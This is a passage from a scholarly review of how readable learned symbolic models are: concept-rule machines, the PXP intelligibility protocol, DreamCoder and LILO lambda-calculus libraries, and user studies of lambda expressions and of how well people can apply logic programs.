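Srinivasan and colleagues prove that these operators are enough to derive every clause in the user's specified language, up to logical equivalence. In any clause, each end condition and everything it depends on form the body of a simple clause. Together, these simple clauses contain all of the original conditions. Joining them with ρ2 brings the conditions back together, but with separate copies of any variable that the simple clauses shared. Equating the copies with ρ1 restores the original clause.

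A joined clause is true exactly when both of its parts are true, so an ordinary unit could compute its value from theirs. The values of the parts are not enough to compute an equated clause. Trains t1 and t2 both score 1 on C₁ and 1 on C₂, yet the equated clause is true of one and false of the other. The program has to check the clause against the train and the background knowledge. The CRM does this at every node, which is the main thing it can do that a DRM's hidden layers cannot.

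The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists, but a learner still has to find it. Srinivasan and colleagues build their networks randomly, drawing simple clauses for the input nodes and composing them in later layers, and then train the weights. Each network contains only a small sample of the clauses the operators could produce.

### The clause as a gate

Each node i above the inputs has a clause, with value fᵢ(a) for the object a, and an ordinary activation function gᵢ. The node's output is

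hᵢ(a) = fᵢ(a) · gᵢ(Σ wⱼᵢ hⱼ(a))

The sum runs over the nodes j that feed into node i, and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from j to i. Everything after the multiplication sign is a normal hidden unit. The clause in front of it acts as a gate, so the node outputs 0 whatever the weights are if the clause is false, and outputs the hidden unit's value if the clause is true.

A three-node network can show this on the trains. Node 1 has the clause C₁ (some car is short), and node 2 has C₂ (some car is closed). Node 3 joins and equates them in one step, so its clause is that some car is both short and closed. The function g is max(0, ·), and the invented weights are 0.8 from node 1 and 0.5 from node 2.

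| Node | Clause | t1: clause | t1: output | t2: clause | t2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | some car is short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | some car is closed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | one and the same car is short and closed | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

For both trains, the weighted sum at node 3 is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The gate lets it through for t1 and blocks it for t2. An explanation in a CRM is a node together with the nodes its clause was composed from, so the explanation for t1 is this whole graph. It reads naturally as "train t1 has a short car and a closed car, and they are the same car." A reader can check each step against the train.

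The clause specifies only when a node may be active. If the weight from node 1 were −0.8, the sum would be −0.3, and node 3 would output 0 for t1 even though t1 has a short closed car. The weights also determine what an active node contributes. If node 3 feeds the output for "eastbound" with a weight of 2, a short closed car adds 2.6 to the score. With a weight of −2, it subtracts 2.6, although the clause at node 3 is the same. In a network of realistic size, dozens of other nodes may also raise or lower the score. A reader who wants to know why the network classified a train as eastbound therefore needs the numbers as well as the clauses, and the numbers are no easier to read than those in the hidden unit with four inputs.

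Unlike an ordinary network, the CRM gives its intermediate nodes exact conditions in familiar vocabulary. This makes its concepts readable, but the way it weights them is just as opaque.

### Where the right reason is known

Srinivasan and colleagues used two measures to test how well their CRMs explain other models. Predictive fidelity is how often the CRM gives the same output as the model it explains. Explanatory fidelity is how often its explanation contains the reason known to be correct. The second measure requires problems where that reason is known, and they used two, Trains and Chess.

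On the Trains task, where the known reason a train goes east is that it has a short closed car, the CRM scored 1.0 for both predictive and explanatory fidelity. The Chess task is to recognise illegal positions of a white king, a white rook and a black king. The CRM's answers there were all correct, for a predictive fidelity of 1.0, but its explanations were wrong about a tenth of the time, for an explanatory fidelity of 0.9 against a baseline of 0.7.

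The best argument for the design is probably that Srinivasan and colleagues could trace some of its errors to a written definition, which an ordinary hidden unit doesn't have. Of 10,000 positions, 1,044 had explanations inconsistent with the known rules, and these faulty explanations reduced to 19 clauses. The researchers could read the clauses, and they traced some of them to the way the background knowledge defined "adjacent". That word could cause trouble because its everyday meaning doesn't settle whether a file is adjacent to itself. If it isn't, a rule that requires both adjacent files and adjacent ranks will miss kings on e4 and e5, which stand next to each other on the same file.

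The score is harder to interpret. A CRM's explanation is a graph of clauses, and it counts as correct if an acceptable clause appears anywhere in the graph. For the train t1, the acceptable clause is at the top, and the other two nodes are its parts. But an explanation would also count as correct if the clause for a short closed car were an intermediate step towards a clause that also required, say, a triangular load, which a reader would naturally take to be part of the reason. Larger graphs also have more chances to include an acceptable clause. A stricter measure would have required the final clause to be acceptable, or tested whether people could pick out the reason after reading the graph.

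It is also unclear how the researchers scored negative cases. The known rule only gives a reason for going east, so westbound trains have no acceptable clauses for an explanation to contain. Under the plain reading of the definition, every westbound train should therefore count as a failure. But the score on Trains was perfect, so if the test trains included any westbound ones, the researchers must have either passed them automatically or left them out of the calculation.

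The failure rate on Chess depends on whether legal positions passed automatically. Suppose they did, and that about three in ten positions were illegal, as a baseline of 0.7 would imply if it came from always guessing the more common class. All 1,044 failures would then be among some 3,000 illegal positions, so the explanation would have been wrong for about 35 per cent of the cases that needed one, compared with 10 per cent of all positions.

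### Explaining a network that predicts drug activity

For a more realistic test, Srinivasan and colleagues used ten datasets on how chemical compounds affect particular cancer cell lines. The model to be explained was a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points and bonds as links, and passes numbers between neighbouring atoms. The CRM's predictions matched the network's on 81 per cent of compounds on average. A baseline that always predicted the more common class would have matched on 66 per cent, so the CRM removed a bit under half of the baseline's mismatches. On two of the datasets, DLD_1 and DMS_114, the CRM did worse than the baseline.

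The CRM agrees with the graph network on 81 per cent of compounds. It can't explain the network's predictions for the rest, because it predicts the opposite. Even where the two agree, they may reach the same prediction in different ways, in which case the CRM's reasoning doesn't explain the network's. Predictive fidelity can't reveal this because it measures only whether the predictions match. On Chess, the CRM matched every answer, but its explanations were faulty for about a tenth of them. Explanatory fidelity could have helped, but the researchers couldn't calculate it because nobody knows the correct explanations for these compounds.

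They also tried several CRMs at once, and in this test fidelity rose from 0.75 to 0.83 and then to 0.85 as they added networks. But adding a network can never lower the score, because a compound counted as matched if any one of the networks agreed with the graph network. With only two classes, one network that always answered "active" and another that always answered "inactive" would together reach a fidelity of 1.0 while explaining nothing. If the networks made independent errors, two of them with a fidelity of 0.75 would reach 1 − 0.25² = 0.94, so the observed figures suggest that the CRMs mostly failed on the same compounds. A user whose CRMs disagree can only choose among them by looking at the graph network's answer first.

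Chemists could instead drop the graph network and use the CRM's own predictions, which come with the clauses used to produce them. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the CRM's accuracy with that of the graph network, a DRM and CILP++, an earlier system that feeds ILP features into a neural network. The CRM was generally less accurate than the graph network, but a chemist choosing which compounds to synthesise may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a reason that can be checked.

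No chemist judged the CRM's explanations of these compounds, so whether chemists would find them useful is unknown. A chemist would know the terms, because the clauses combine rings, functional groups and the connections between them. But King's complaint about apples and oranges applies especially to these clauses, because they are composed at random, with no preference for conditions that belong together.

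### A protocol for intelligibility

Srinivasan and his co-author A. Baskar were also working on how to tell whether someone has understood an explanation. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), they and their colleagues stress that symbolic explanations do not automatically make a system's exchanges with people intelligible to both sides. They treat intelligibility as a property of a particular exchange between a particular sender and receiver.

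In their protocol, called PXP for "predict and explain", two parties discuss one case at a time. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The tag depends on whether the sender agrees with what the other party has just said:

| | Agrees with the explanation | Disagrees with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the prediction | ratify | revise if possible, otherwise refute |
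| Disagrees with the prediction | revise if possible, otherwise refute | reject |

"Revise" means the sender changed its own view. An exchange is one-way intelligible for a party if that party ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both parties. For example, a machine offers an explanation and a person refutes it. If the machine then revises and the person ratifies the new version, the exchange is two-way intelligible. If the machine instead sends a correct prediction with a gibberish explanation, and the person refutes it and leaves, the exchange is intelligible to neither party.

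These definitions are very useful because anyone can apply them to a log of messages, but their weakness is that they treat understanding as a kind of agreement. Baskar and colleagues list six axioms before introducing the protocol, one of which states that if a person refutes a machine's explanation, the explanation is intelligible to that person. This seems right, because one usually has to understand a claim to refute it. Yet under the definition, an exchange doesn't count as intelligible if the person only refutes. They acknowledge the problem in a footnote about a mathematical proof. The tag "refute" is the same whether the reader found a mistake in the proof or couldn't follow it.

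### A radiologist, a security expert and a pathologist

Baskar and colleagues apply the protocol to earlier systems that expert readers had used, including one that diagnoses Covid-19 from chest X-rays. This system, described in *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays* (Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020), uses neural networks trained to detect clinical findings, such as an enlarged heart or hazy areas in the lungs, and feeds these findings into a decision tree. Each case's path down the tree becomes a written explanation, with conditions such as "pneumothorax probability is low". These conditions describe a single image and involve no relations between objects, so they are simpler than the clauses in a CRM. The system was nearly as accurate as a single large network (97.3 per cent against 98.5 per cent).

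A radiologist from Britain's National Health Service judged written explanations and saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network, for 30 images. The radiologist found the written explanations at least somewhat useful for 18 images and the maps at least somewhat useful for 21. Khincha and colleagues then compared both with baselines that ignored the diagnosis, using a table of the detected findings and their probabilities for the text and an outline of the lungs for the maps. The radiologist preferred 13 of the 18 useful written explanations to the table and rated the other 5 equal to it. Of the 21 useful maps, the radiologist rated only 5 better than the outline and 8 worse.

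There is little evidence from domain experts comparing symbolic explanations with pictures of what a network responds to. This result favours the symbolic explanation, but it comes from one radiologist, and the ratings measure something looser than understanding. The radiologist rated the outline of the lungs "useful" for 21 images, more often than either kind of explanation, even though the outline explains nothing about the diagnosis. The text uses terms that every radiologist knows, which helps make it readable, but neural networks decided whether a finding such as "cardiomegaly" applied to an image. The explanation is symbolic only down to the level of these findings, so a reader has to trust the networks' decisions about them.

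Baskar and colleagues report that the radiologist ratified 17 of the 30 explanations, refuted 11 and rejected 2. Under the protocol, only the 17 count as intelligible. One of the refuted explanations was that a patient did not have Covid, partly because the probability of air-space opacification was low. The radiologist replied that the explanation failed to mention an opacification in the right upper lobe, which was consistent with Covid. Someone who can point to the exact condition that is wrong has surely understood the explanation, so 17 out of 30 is likely to underestimate how many explanations the radiologist could read.

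None of these exchanges was two-way intelligible, because the system could not revise its model in reply. ACUITY, a tool for detecting cyberattacks, can revise its model, and its explanations are clauses because it is built on the ILP system Aleph. A security expert enters an incident, reads the rule that Aleph generates, and can accept it or correct it, for example by supplying a counterexample. Baskar and colleagues looked at logs of two sessions in which the expert objected to an explanation and the system produced a new one. The logs do not show whether the expert stopped because the last rule was right or because they had given up. Baskar and colleagues classify the sessions as two-way intelligible provided that the expert stopped because the rule was right.

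The most impressive case is PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s for interpreting chemical pathology reports. It started with about 200 rules. Over about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming skills extended it to 950 rules just by reading its conclusions and the rules behind them and correcting the ones that were wrong. The system interpreted around 500 reports a day with an accuracy of about 92 per cent, counting a conclusion as correct only if the reasons for it were also right. A commercial successor had about 3,000 rules by 2013 and stayed in use until October 2022.

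PEIRS shows that a domain expert can read and repair the rules of a large system. But it had several advantages over a CRM. The pathologist had written most of its rules, in the language of the laboratory, whereas a CRM's clauses come from a random search. The pathologist also had to read only the short sequence of rules that led to one conclusion. PEIRS wasn't compared with another format, so we don't know whether some other representation would have worked equally well.

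Baskar and colleagues also use the protocol in the other direction, to ask whether a machine can understand human knowledge. In earlier experiments by the same group, human chemical knowledge written as clauses improved one kind of neural network on 71 of 73 datasets, and they treat the improvement as a sign that the clauses were intelligible to the network. The group had conceded that a chemist could not understand the resulting models. Putting clauses into a network evidently doesn't guarantee a readable model, and the CRM addresses this problem.

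### From clauses to conversation

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) describes the first working version of the protocol. It mediated between people and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which explained itself in English instead of logical clauses. In the radiology test, a database of expert reports stood in for the person. In the drug test, the model proposed ways of synthesising small molecules, and a chemist from the research team responded. Two more chemists then did the drug task, one with less training in chemistry but more in computing (h1), and the other the reverse (h2). The table gives the number of sessions out of 20.

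| | Radiology database | Team's chemist | Chemist h1 | Chemist h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side only ratified or revised | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Same, with at least one revision by the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine only ratified or revised, with at least one revision | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The first row looks like a great success. Two later surveys of communication protocols for AI agents include PXP. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) cites the experiments as empirical support for PXP's potential, and *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes it as a formal way to "capture and measure the degree of mutual understanding".

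The third row needs more caution. Mestha and colleagues call this property "ultra-strong intelligibility", after Michie's criterion, and no session had it for the human side. The zero in the radiology column was inevitable because the human side there was a database with fixed entries, but the chemists could have changed their minds. The sessions in the second row are exactly those in which the human side accepted the model's first answer. The chemistry sessions among them show that the model's plan looked right to the chemist, who may already have known how to make the molecule.

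The label also implies more than the property would establish. Michie's criterion requires people to perform better after the machine has taught them, whereas the protocol only requires them to revise their view. To connect the two, Baskar and colleagues explicitly assume that anyone who revises their view to agree with the other party improves by doing so. The sessions with h1 and h2 show that the corresponding assumption about machines can be false. In the controlled tests, the model revised its answer only if this raised its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Without that check, it could accept the chemists' feedback, and so count as finding it intelligible, without performing better.

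Mestha and colleagues conclude that readability is necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient. They also found that h1, the chemist with less chemical training, had more intelligible sessions than h2 (19 against 17), which they attribute to chance variation in the model's plans. Chance plausibly explains so small a difference. But a measure based on agreement would tend to produce the same result even without chance, because a person who knows less chemistry has fewer grounds for objecting to a bad plan.

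## Programs written in lambda calculus

Srinivasan and colleagues offered the CRM partly as an alternative to DreamCoder, which also builds complex concepts from simpler ones but writes them as lambda terms. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) call programs "richly human-interpretable". They also print two forms of a learned program that sorts a list of numbers. The first makes five function calls, and they say it reads naturally as an instruction to get the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second makes 32 calls, and they call it "long and cryptic". Both forms are lambda terms, so whether people can read a lambda program evidently depends on more than the notation.

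### Variables without letters

The logician Alonzo Church devised lambda calculus in the 1930s as a minimal language for functions. The term `λx. x + 1` stands for the function that takes a number x and adds 1 to it, so `(λx. x + 1) 5` equals 6. A function with two inputs is written as one function inside another. For example, `λx. λy. x + y` takes x and returns a second function, which takes y and adds the two. These functions can be used where they are written without being named, whereas a logical clause needs a named predicate in its head, even if the name is just `p`.

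The choice of letter makes no difference, since `λx. x + 1` and `λz. z + 1` are the same function. Many learning systems therefore drop the letters, so that identical functions look identical, and use de Bruijn indices instead. `$0` is the variable of the nearest enclosing λ, `$1` is the variable of the next λ out, and so on. Functions also come before their inputs, so `λx. λy. x + y` becomes

`(λ (λ (+ $1 $0)))`

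An index counts outwards from the place where it stands. One variable can therefore have different numbers in different parts of a term, and one number can stand for different variables. Take `λx. x × ((λy. x + y) 3)`, which multiplies x by x + 3. With indices it is

`(λ (× $0 ((λ (+ $1 $0)) 3)))`

The first `$0` refers to x. Inside the second λ, `$1` refers to x and `$0` refers to y. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) explains that software has to raise or lower some of the indices when it moves an expression into or out of a λ. A person reading the term has to make the same adjustments in their head.

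### Learning by compression

DreamCoder starts with a few primitive functions and typically 100 to 200 tasks, many of which consist of a few input-output examples. It then repeats a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, from most to least probable according to a neural network. In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that the solutions share and adds it to a library as new functions. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network on its earlier solutions and on programs assembled at random from the library. Because the library has grown, programs that were too long to find in one cycle may be short enough to find in the next.

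The abstraction phase determines what people will later have to read. For tasks with exact answers, DreamCoder looks for the library with the lowest value of

cost = length of the library + Σ length of the shortest rewriting of each solution

The sum runs over the solved tasks, and each rewriting may use the functions in the library. A new function makes the library longer, so it has to shorten the rewritten programs by more than its own length. The trade-off is much the same as in Knorf, which works with logic programs.

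The code that programs share is often hidden until they are rewritten. In one example, DreamCoder has found a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Both can be rewritten to use *map*, a function that applies another function to each item of a list. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set, and DreamCoder represents them all in a data structure of about a million nodes. On list problems, it later learned *filter*, then used that to define the maximum of a list, then the nth largest item, and finally sorting. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the 32-call version of the sorting program by brute force would have taken over 10⁷² years.

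Some of the learned functions match concepts that people already have. Given numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, DreamCoder learned 93 per cent of them in eight cycles, after building functions for vector sums, inner products and inverse-square laws. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore understated its range when they wrote that its demonstrations were all very simple and geometric. However, DreamCoder doesn't name the functions it learns, and nothing in its objective rewards naming them. Ellis and colleagues inspected its drawing library themselves and judged it interpretable.

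Bowers and colleagues built a faster compressor, Stitch, which later systems have adopted. Their introductory example contains these three fragments of code:

`+ 3 (× (+ 2 4) 2)`

`+ 3 (× 4 (+ 3 x))`

`+ 3 (× x (+ 2 1))`

Stitch builds a candidate function from the outside in, leaving holes for the unfinished parts. The partial candidate `+ 3 ??` matches all three fragments. Filling a hole makes a candidate more specific, so it can lose matches but never gain any. The total size of the matching fragments is therefore an upper limit on what any completion of the candidate could save, and Stitch drops the candidate if it has already found something better. Here the search ends with

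`fn0 = λα. λβ. + 3 (× α β)`

and the first fragment becomes `fn0 (+ 2 4) 2`. Each of the three uses saves two symbols, while the body of fn0 costs five, so by this simple count the code is one symbol shorter overall. Bowers and colleagues report that Stitch runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and compresses about as well.

Stitch numbers its functions instead of naming them, and fn0 would be hard to name. It computes three plus the product of two numbers, which is easy to describe but isn't a concept anyone would teach. Stitch also compares programs by their form rather than their meaning. As Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) point out in *AbstractBeam*, this makes x + 1 and 1 + x look different, so a library can end up with several versions of one idea.

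### Decoding fn_43

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, combined Stitch with language models. One of their sets of tasks, REGEX, consists of edits to English words, such as "if there is d replace that with y". From the solutions, Stitch extracted this function and numbered it fn_43:

`(λ (λ (λ (flatten (map (λ (if (match $1 $0) $2 $0)) (split empty_string $2))))))`

The three λs at the front take three inputs, w, x and y. According to the function's type, w is a whole word, and x and y are pieces of text. The fourth λ, in the middle, takes an input c and belongs to the function that map applies to each item of a list. The indices are as follows.

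| Variable | Index outside the inner λ | Index inside the inner λ |
|---|---|---|
| w, the whole word | `$2` | `$3` |
| x, the second input | `$1` | `$2` |
| y, the third input | `$0` | `$1` |
| c, one item of the list | none | `$0` |

The last part, `(split empty_string $2)`, is outside the inner λ, so `$2` is w. Splitting a word at the empty string breaks it into single letters, and c stands for each of these letters.

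Next comes the inner function, `(λ (if (match $1 $0) $2 $0))`. Everything has moved up by one, so `$1` is y, `$0` is c and `$2` is x. The function returns x if y matches the letter c, and otherwise returns c unchanged. This `$2` is a different variable from the `$2` a few symbols later. Finally, map runs the inner function on every letter, and flatten joins the results into a word. With letters restored, the term is

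`λw. λx. λy. flatten (map (λc. if (match y c) x c) (split empty_string w))`

The function fn_43 replaces every letter that matches y with x. Given the word "dad", with x as "y" and y as "d", it splits the word into d, a, d, turns these into y, a, y, and returns "yay". The replacement comes before the letter to be replaced, the reverse of the order in the English instruction. A similar function in another of LILO's libraries takes them in the opposite order, so readers can't rely on a convention.

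### One relation in both notations

The grandparent relation makes for a fairer comparison, because it is the kind of concept that clauses suit. As a clause it is

grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)

As a lambda term, first with letters and then with indices, it might be

`λx. λy. some (λz. and (parent x z) (parent z y)) people`

`(λ (λ (some (λ (and (parent $2 $0) (parent $0 $1))) people)))`

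Here *people* is a list of everyone in the data, and *some* takes a test and a list and returns true if any item on the list passes the test.

To read the clause, one has to know what the arrow and the comma mean, that a letter stands for the same person throughout, and that, by an unstated convention, Z means "some person" because it appears only in the body. The lambda term makes this last point explicit with the word *some*, which should help a newcomer. But its reader has to understand that the outer λs take two inputs one at a time, and that one argument of *some* is a function, which *some* applies to each person in turn. Readers of ordinary clauses don't have to deal with functions as arguments, since the conditions in those clauses take trains, cars or people as arguments and never other conditions.

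The version with indices is even harder to read, because the index for a person depends on where it appears. The person the clause always calls X is `$2` inside the test but would be `$1` just outside it, and anyone who mixes up `$1` and `$2` will read the relation backwards, as "grandchild".

A learner may not have *some* among its primitives, either. When Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder little more than a few Lisp functions from 1959, it first invented *fold*, which goes through a list while updating a running result, and then its counterpart *unfold*, and built its other list functions from those two. With *fold*, the grandparent relation becomes

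`(λ (λ (fold people false (λ (λ (or (and (parent $3 $1) (parent $1 $2)) $0))))))`

The running result, `$0`, starts as false and becomes true when the program reaches a person who is a child of the first input and a parent of the second. The program still uses the familiar predicate *parent*, but few people who have never programmed would recognise that it defines a grandparent. A clause for the same relation could hardly be this indirect.

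### Two complaints about lambda terms

Srinivasan and colleagues call it "daunting" to encode what experts know and to interpret what the system has learned. They cite no study and describe no reader who struggled. Grand and colleagues make a similar complaint about DreamCoder's libraries, which they say require "both domain expertise and knowledge of lambda calculus to decipher". They also give no evidence, at least where they make the claim. Both groups were introducing a system meant to do better.

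Readers need domain expertise just as much for clauses, as the rule about drug substitutions showed. The complaint specific to these programs is that readers must also learn lambda calculus.

The nearest thing to a demonstration that these programs can be hard to read comes from researchers who call programs "inherently interpretable". In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) used DreamCoder to imitate a neural network that steers an agent through a maze. One of their programs reproduces 24 steps of the agent's behaviour and fits on a single line, because most of the computation happens inside a learned function called f5. The line gives f5 four inputs: the agent's view of the maze, the two coordinates of a square, and a kind of object to compare with that square, which depends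 on the direction the agent is facing. Nobody could tell from this line what the agent will do without knowing f5, which contains five other learned functions nested inside one another. Eberhardinger and colleagues print f5 in full with comments marking where each function starts and ends, explain it in a long paragraph, and colour in the squares of the maze that the program checks. Even so, the order of inputs seems to confuse experts too. Their text places one square at (1,2) and their caption places it at (2,1), probably because the function that looks up squares takes the row first.

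The agent's full runs last up to 1,000 steps, and a program that imitates 24 of them may not reflect how the network chooses its moves, whatever notation it is written in. Eberhardinger and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can be wrong.

### A language model as the reader

LILO tested learned libraries with a language model, rather than a person, as the reader. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, received a list of available functions, some solved examples and a new task, and had to write a program for the task in lambda notation. Besides REGEX, the tasks included CLEVR, which asks questions about scenes of coloured objects, and LOGO, which requires programs that draw figures.

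Codex solved fewer tasks with Stitch's functions than without them. Grand and colleagues had expected the functions to make the work easier, since Codex could now express a long piece of code in a few symbols. They suspected that names such as fn_43 had the same effect as deliberately obscured code, so they added a step called AutoDoc. In this step, a second language model receives each learned function's code and some examples of its use, and writes a readable name and a description. Codex then uses the documented library. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs, before Grand and colleagues added conventional search.

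| What Codex could use | REGEX | CLEVR | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitives only | 76.13 | 88.67 | 32.13 |
| Primitives and anonymous functions | 53.20 | 85.76 | 21.02 |
| Primitives and documented functions | 62.93 | 88.03 | 21.02 |

On REGEX, Codex's average score fell by 22.93 points with anonymous functions. Grand and colleagues report a loss of 30.60 points, but that figure compares the best run with primitives (90.00) to the best run with anonymous functions (59.40), whereas their figures for CLEVR and LOGO compare averages. Adding documentation recovered 9.73 points on REGEX, about 42 per cent of the average loss, but recovered nothing on LOGO.

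Three runs are very few for results that vary this much. With anonymous functions on LOGO, the standard deviation was 20.88, about as large as the average, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The result for REGEX is more convincing, though the runs with primitives still had a standard deviation of 12.04.

The first row may matter most for the argument about notation. Codex solved three-quarters of the REGEX tasks while reading and writing lambda terms full of indices, so the calculus alone wasn't too hard for it. The anonymous functions were also useful. Grand and colleagues gave each finished library to a search program that doesn't use names, and on REGEX it solved 22 per cent of the tasks with primitives and 50.73 per cent with the anonymous library. Evidently, a library that hinders a machine that has to read it can still greatly help one that only has to run it.

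Codex is a poor substitute for a chemist in testing how readable a program is. It had seen an enormous amount of code in training, and it had to write programs, whereas a domain expert mainly needs to check them. It is also far weaker than today's models, which might well work out what fn_43 does from its body. Grand and colleagues write that AutoDoc also improves readability for people, but they measured gains only for Codex.

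### When the description is wrong

AutoDoc's instructions told the model to return an empty value if it couldn't come up with a good name for a function, but it never returned one. Some of the names it produced are excellent. For example, it gave the name *vowel_regex* to fn_42, which matches a, e, i, o or u, and later functions use that name to define consonants. Other names are poor. It named the function for drawing polygons *turtle_loop_move_rotate*, which describes how the code works but not what it draws. Grand and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind explain why documentation didn't help on LOGO.

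The description of fn_43 is misleading as well. AutoDoc named it *replace_substr* and wrote that it replaces `$1` in the full string `$0` with `$2`. Most readers would take these as the first, second and third inputs, so to change d to y in "dad", they would enter "d" and then "y". But the function takes the replacement before the letter to be replaced, so it would look for a y, find none and return "dad". The description is still partly wrong if the symbols are read as de Bruijn indices. Inside the inner λ, `$1` and `$2` have the roles that AutoDoc gives them, but `$0` is a single letter, not the full string.

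Several other REGEX functions split a word at ".", which in this language matches any letter. AutoDoc described the results as pieces of text "separated by periods", although the inputs are dictionary words. In the CLEVR library, the function *filter_objects_by_material* returns the objects of "the specified material", according to its description, but its code always selects metal.

The most instructive case is a pair of CLEVR functions, *filter_by_color* (fn_55) and *filter_objects_by_color* (fn_58). AutoDoc described them in identical words, as returning the objects in a list that have a given colour. With letters in place of indices and shorter names for the primitives, they are

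`λk. λL. fold L empty (λe. λr. if (colour e = k) (add e r) r)`

`λk. λL. fold L L (λe. λr. map (λi. if (colour i = k) i e) r)`

Both programs go through the list L one object, e, at a time and update a running result r. The first starts with an empty result and adds e if it has colour k. The second starts with the whole list and, at each step, replaces every object of the wrong colour with e.

Suppose the list holds a red cube and a blue ball, and we ask for green objects. The first function correctly returns an empty list. The second starts with the cube and the ball. At the red cube, neither object is green, so both turn into red cubes. At the blue ball, both turn into blue balls, so the function returns two blue balls. If *fold* starts from the other end of the list, the function returns two red cubes instead. Stitch extracts functions only from programs that solved their tasks, so those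 tasks evidently never exposed the error, much as the poker examples never exposed the faulty rule for one pair.

A reader who trusted the two names would treat the functions as interchangeable. To find the difference, they would have to read the bodies, which include three functions nested inside the second one and, in the original, indices up to `$4`. Good names let people read function bodies less often, but don't make the bodies easier to check.

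### Programmers as readers

A defender of lambda calculus could reply that its programs are hard to read because they lack meaningful names. fn_43 would then be hard to read for the same reason as p1 in the grandparent program, and good names would make lambda terms as readable as clauses. LILO's result for REGEX partly supports this reply. The 9.73 points may also understate what accurate descriptions would achieve, since some of AutoDoc's were wrong. The indices are not a major obstacle either, because a program can turn them back into letters.

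But names can't explain all of the difficulty. Codex did better with no learned functions than with documented ones on every set of tasks. A reader has to learn what a new function does before its name is useful, and a function such as fn0 doesn't correspond to anything the reader already knows. Renaming functions also doesn't remove the nesting of functions inside functions.

Experiments with programmers give some idea of how much the nesting matters. Zid, Zampetti and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Pythonic Functional Constructs' Understandability*, gave 209 paid developers short Python snippets and asked them to change what the code did. Some developers received a version with a lambda, and others received one with an ordinary function definition instead. Python lambdas use named variables, so indices did not affect the results.

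Overall, the developers did about equally well with both kinds of function, making 53.33 per cent of the changes correctly with lambdas and 54.76 per cent with ordinary functions. But the results depended on the code's complexity, which Zid and colleagues measured by adding one to the number of conditions and loops. They fitted a model to the 160 developers who had used lambdas before. In this model, the odds of a correct change with an ordinary function were about 0.3 times the odds with a lambda at a complexity of 1, 0.8 times at 2, 2.1 times at 3 and 5.6 times at 4. Lambdas were therefore easier to change than ordinary functions when the code was simple, and harder when it was complicated. By the same measure, fn_43 would score 2 or 3, depending on whether map counts as a loop, and the faulty colour filter would score higher than the correct one.

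Zid and colleagues also showed developers both versions side by side. For lambdas, 84 per cent found the ordinary function easier to understand, 6 per cent preferred the lambda and 10 per cent saw no difference. A descriptive name can't explain the preference in the example that Zid and colleagues print, because the ordinary function there is called *function*. Developers who saw that pair must have based any preference on something else, perhaps the layout or the fact that the lambda version defines a function and applies it in the same line. The preference was much stronger than any difference in performance, which is a reason to be wary of judging readability by asking people.

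An earlier randomised trial found more serious difficulties, although it tested writing rather than reading. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of C++ Lambdas and Programmer Experience* (Uesbeck, Stefik and colleagues, 2016) compared lambdas in C++ with iterators, an older way of going through a list. Students who used lambdas took longer to write correct programs and were less likely to finish. Participants who used lambdas also made more errors that the compiler rejected, which suggests that part of the problem was the particular syntax of C++. Experience accounted for 45.7 per cent of the variation in how long people took.

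Familiarity also mattered in the Python experiment, where developers who used lambdas more often rated them more favourably. Each step up a four-point scale of use, from "never" to more than three-quarters of programming tasks, roughly doubled the odds of a better rating. Most chemists and physicians would be at the bottom of this scale, but they would be just as new to the notation of clauses. Private names can also hamper readers of clauses.

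## The first test of whether people can use learned clauses

The developers who edited Python snippets were scored on correctness rather than on how readable they thought the code was. Muggleton and colleagues tested clauses in a similar way, using an idea from reading tests for schoolchildren. In one such test, a passage explains that people long thought chimpanzees were the cleverest animals after humans, but that dolphins may be cleverer. The pupil is then asked which animals people think may be the cleverest. The share of correct answers measures how well a pupil understood the text. The researchers replaced the passage with a logic program and ran two experiments, one on family relations and one on an invented chemistry. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues had already reported the first in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*

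### What the researchers meant by comprehensibility

Let P be a program and S a population of people. The comprehensibility of P for S is

C(S,P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new cases.

This definition requires that people study P briefly and then answer "without further sight" of it, on new cases sampled at random from the program's domain. An answer is correct if it agrees with P, whether or not P is true of the world. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* therefore calls this notion of comprehensibility "primarily syntactic". For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days would be highly comprehensible, even though it is implausible.

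Four more definitions cover things that might go along with comprehensibility:

- Inspection time, T(S,P), is the mean time people spend studying P before they apply it.
- Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is the proportion of times that people give the correct public name to a predicate p that they have seen only under a private name.
- Naming time, N(S,p), is how long they study the program before they offer a name.
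- Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in P.

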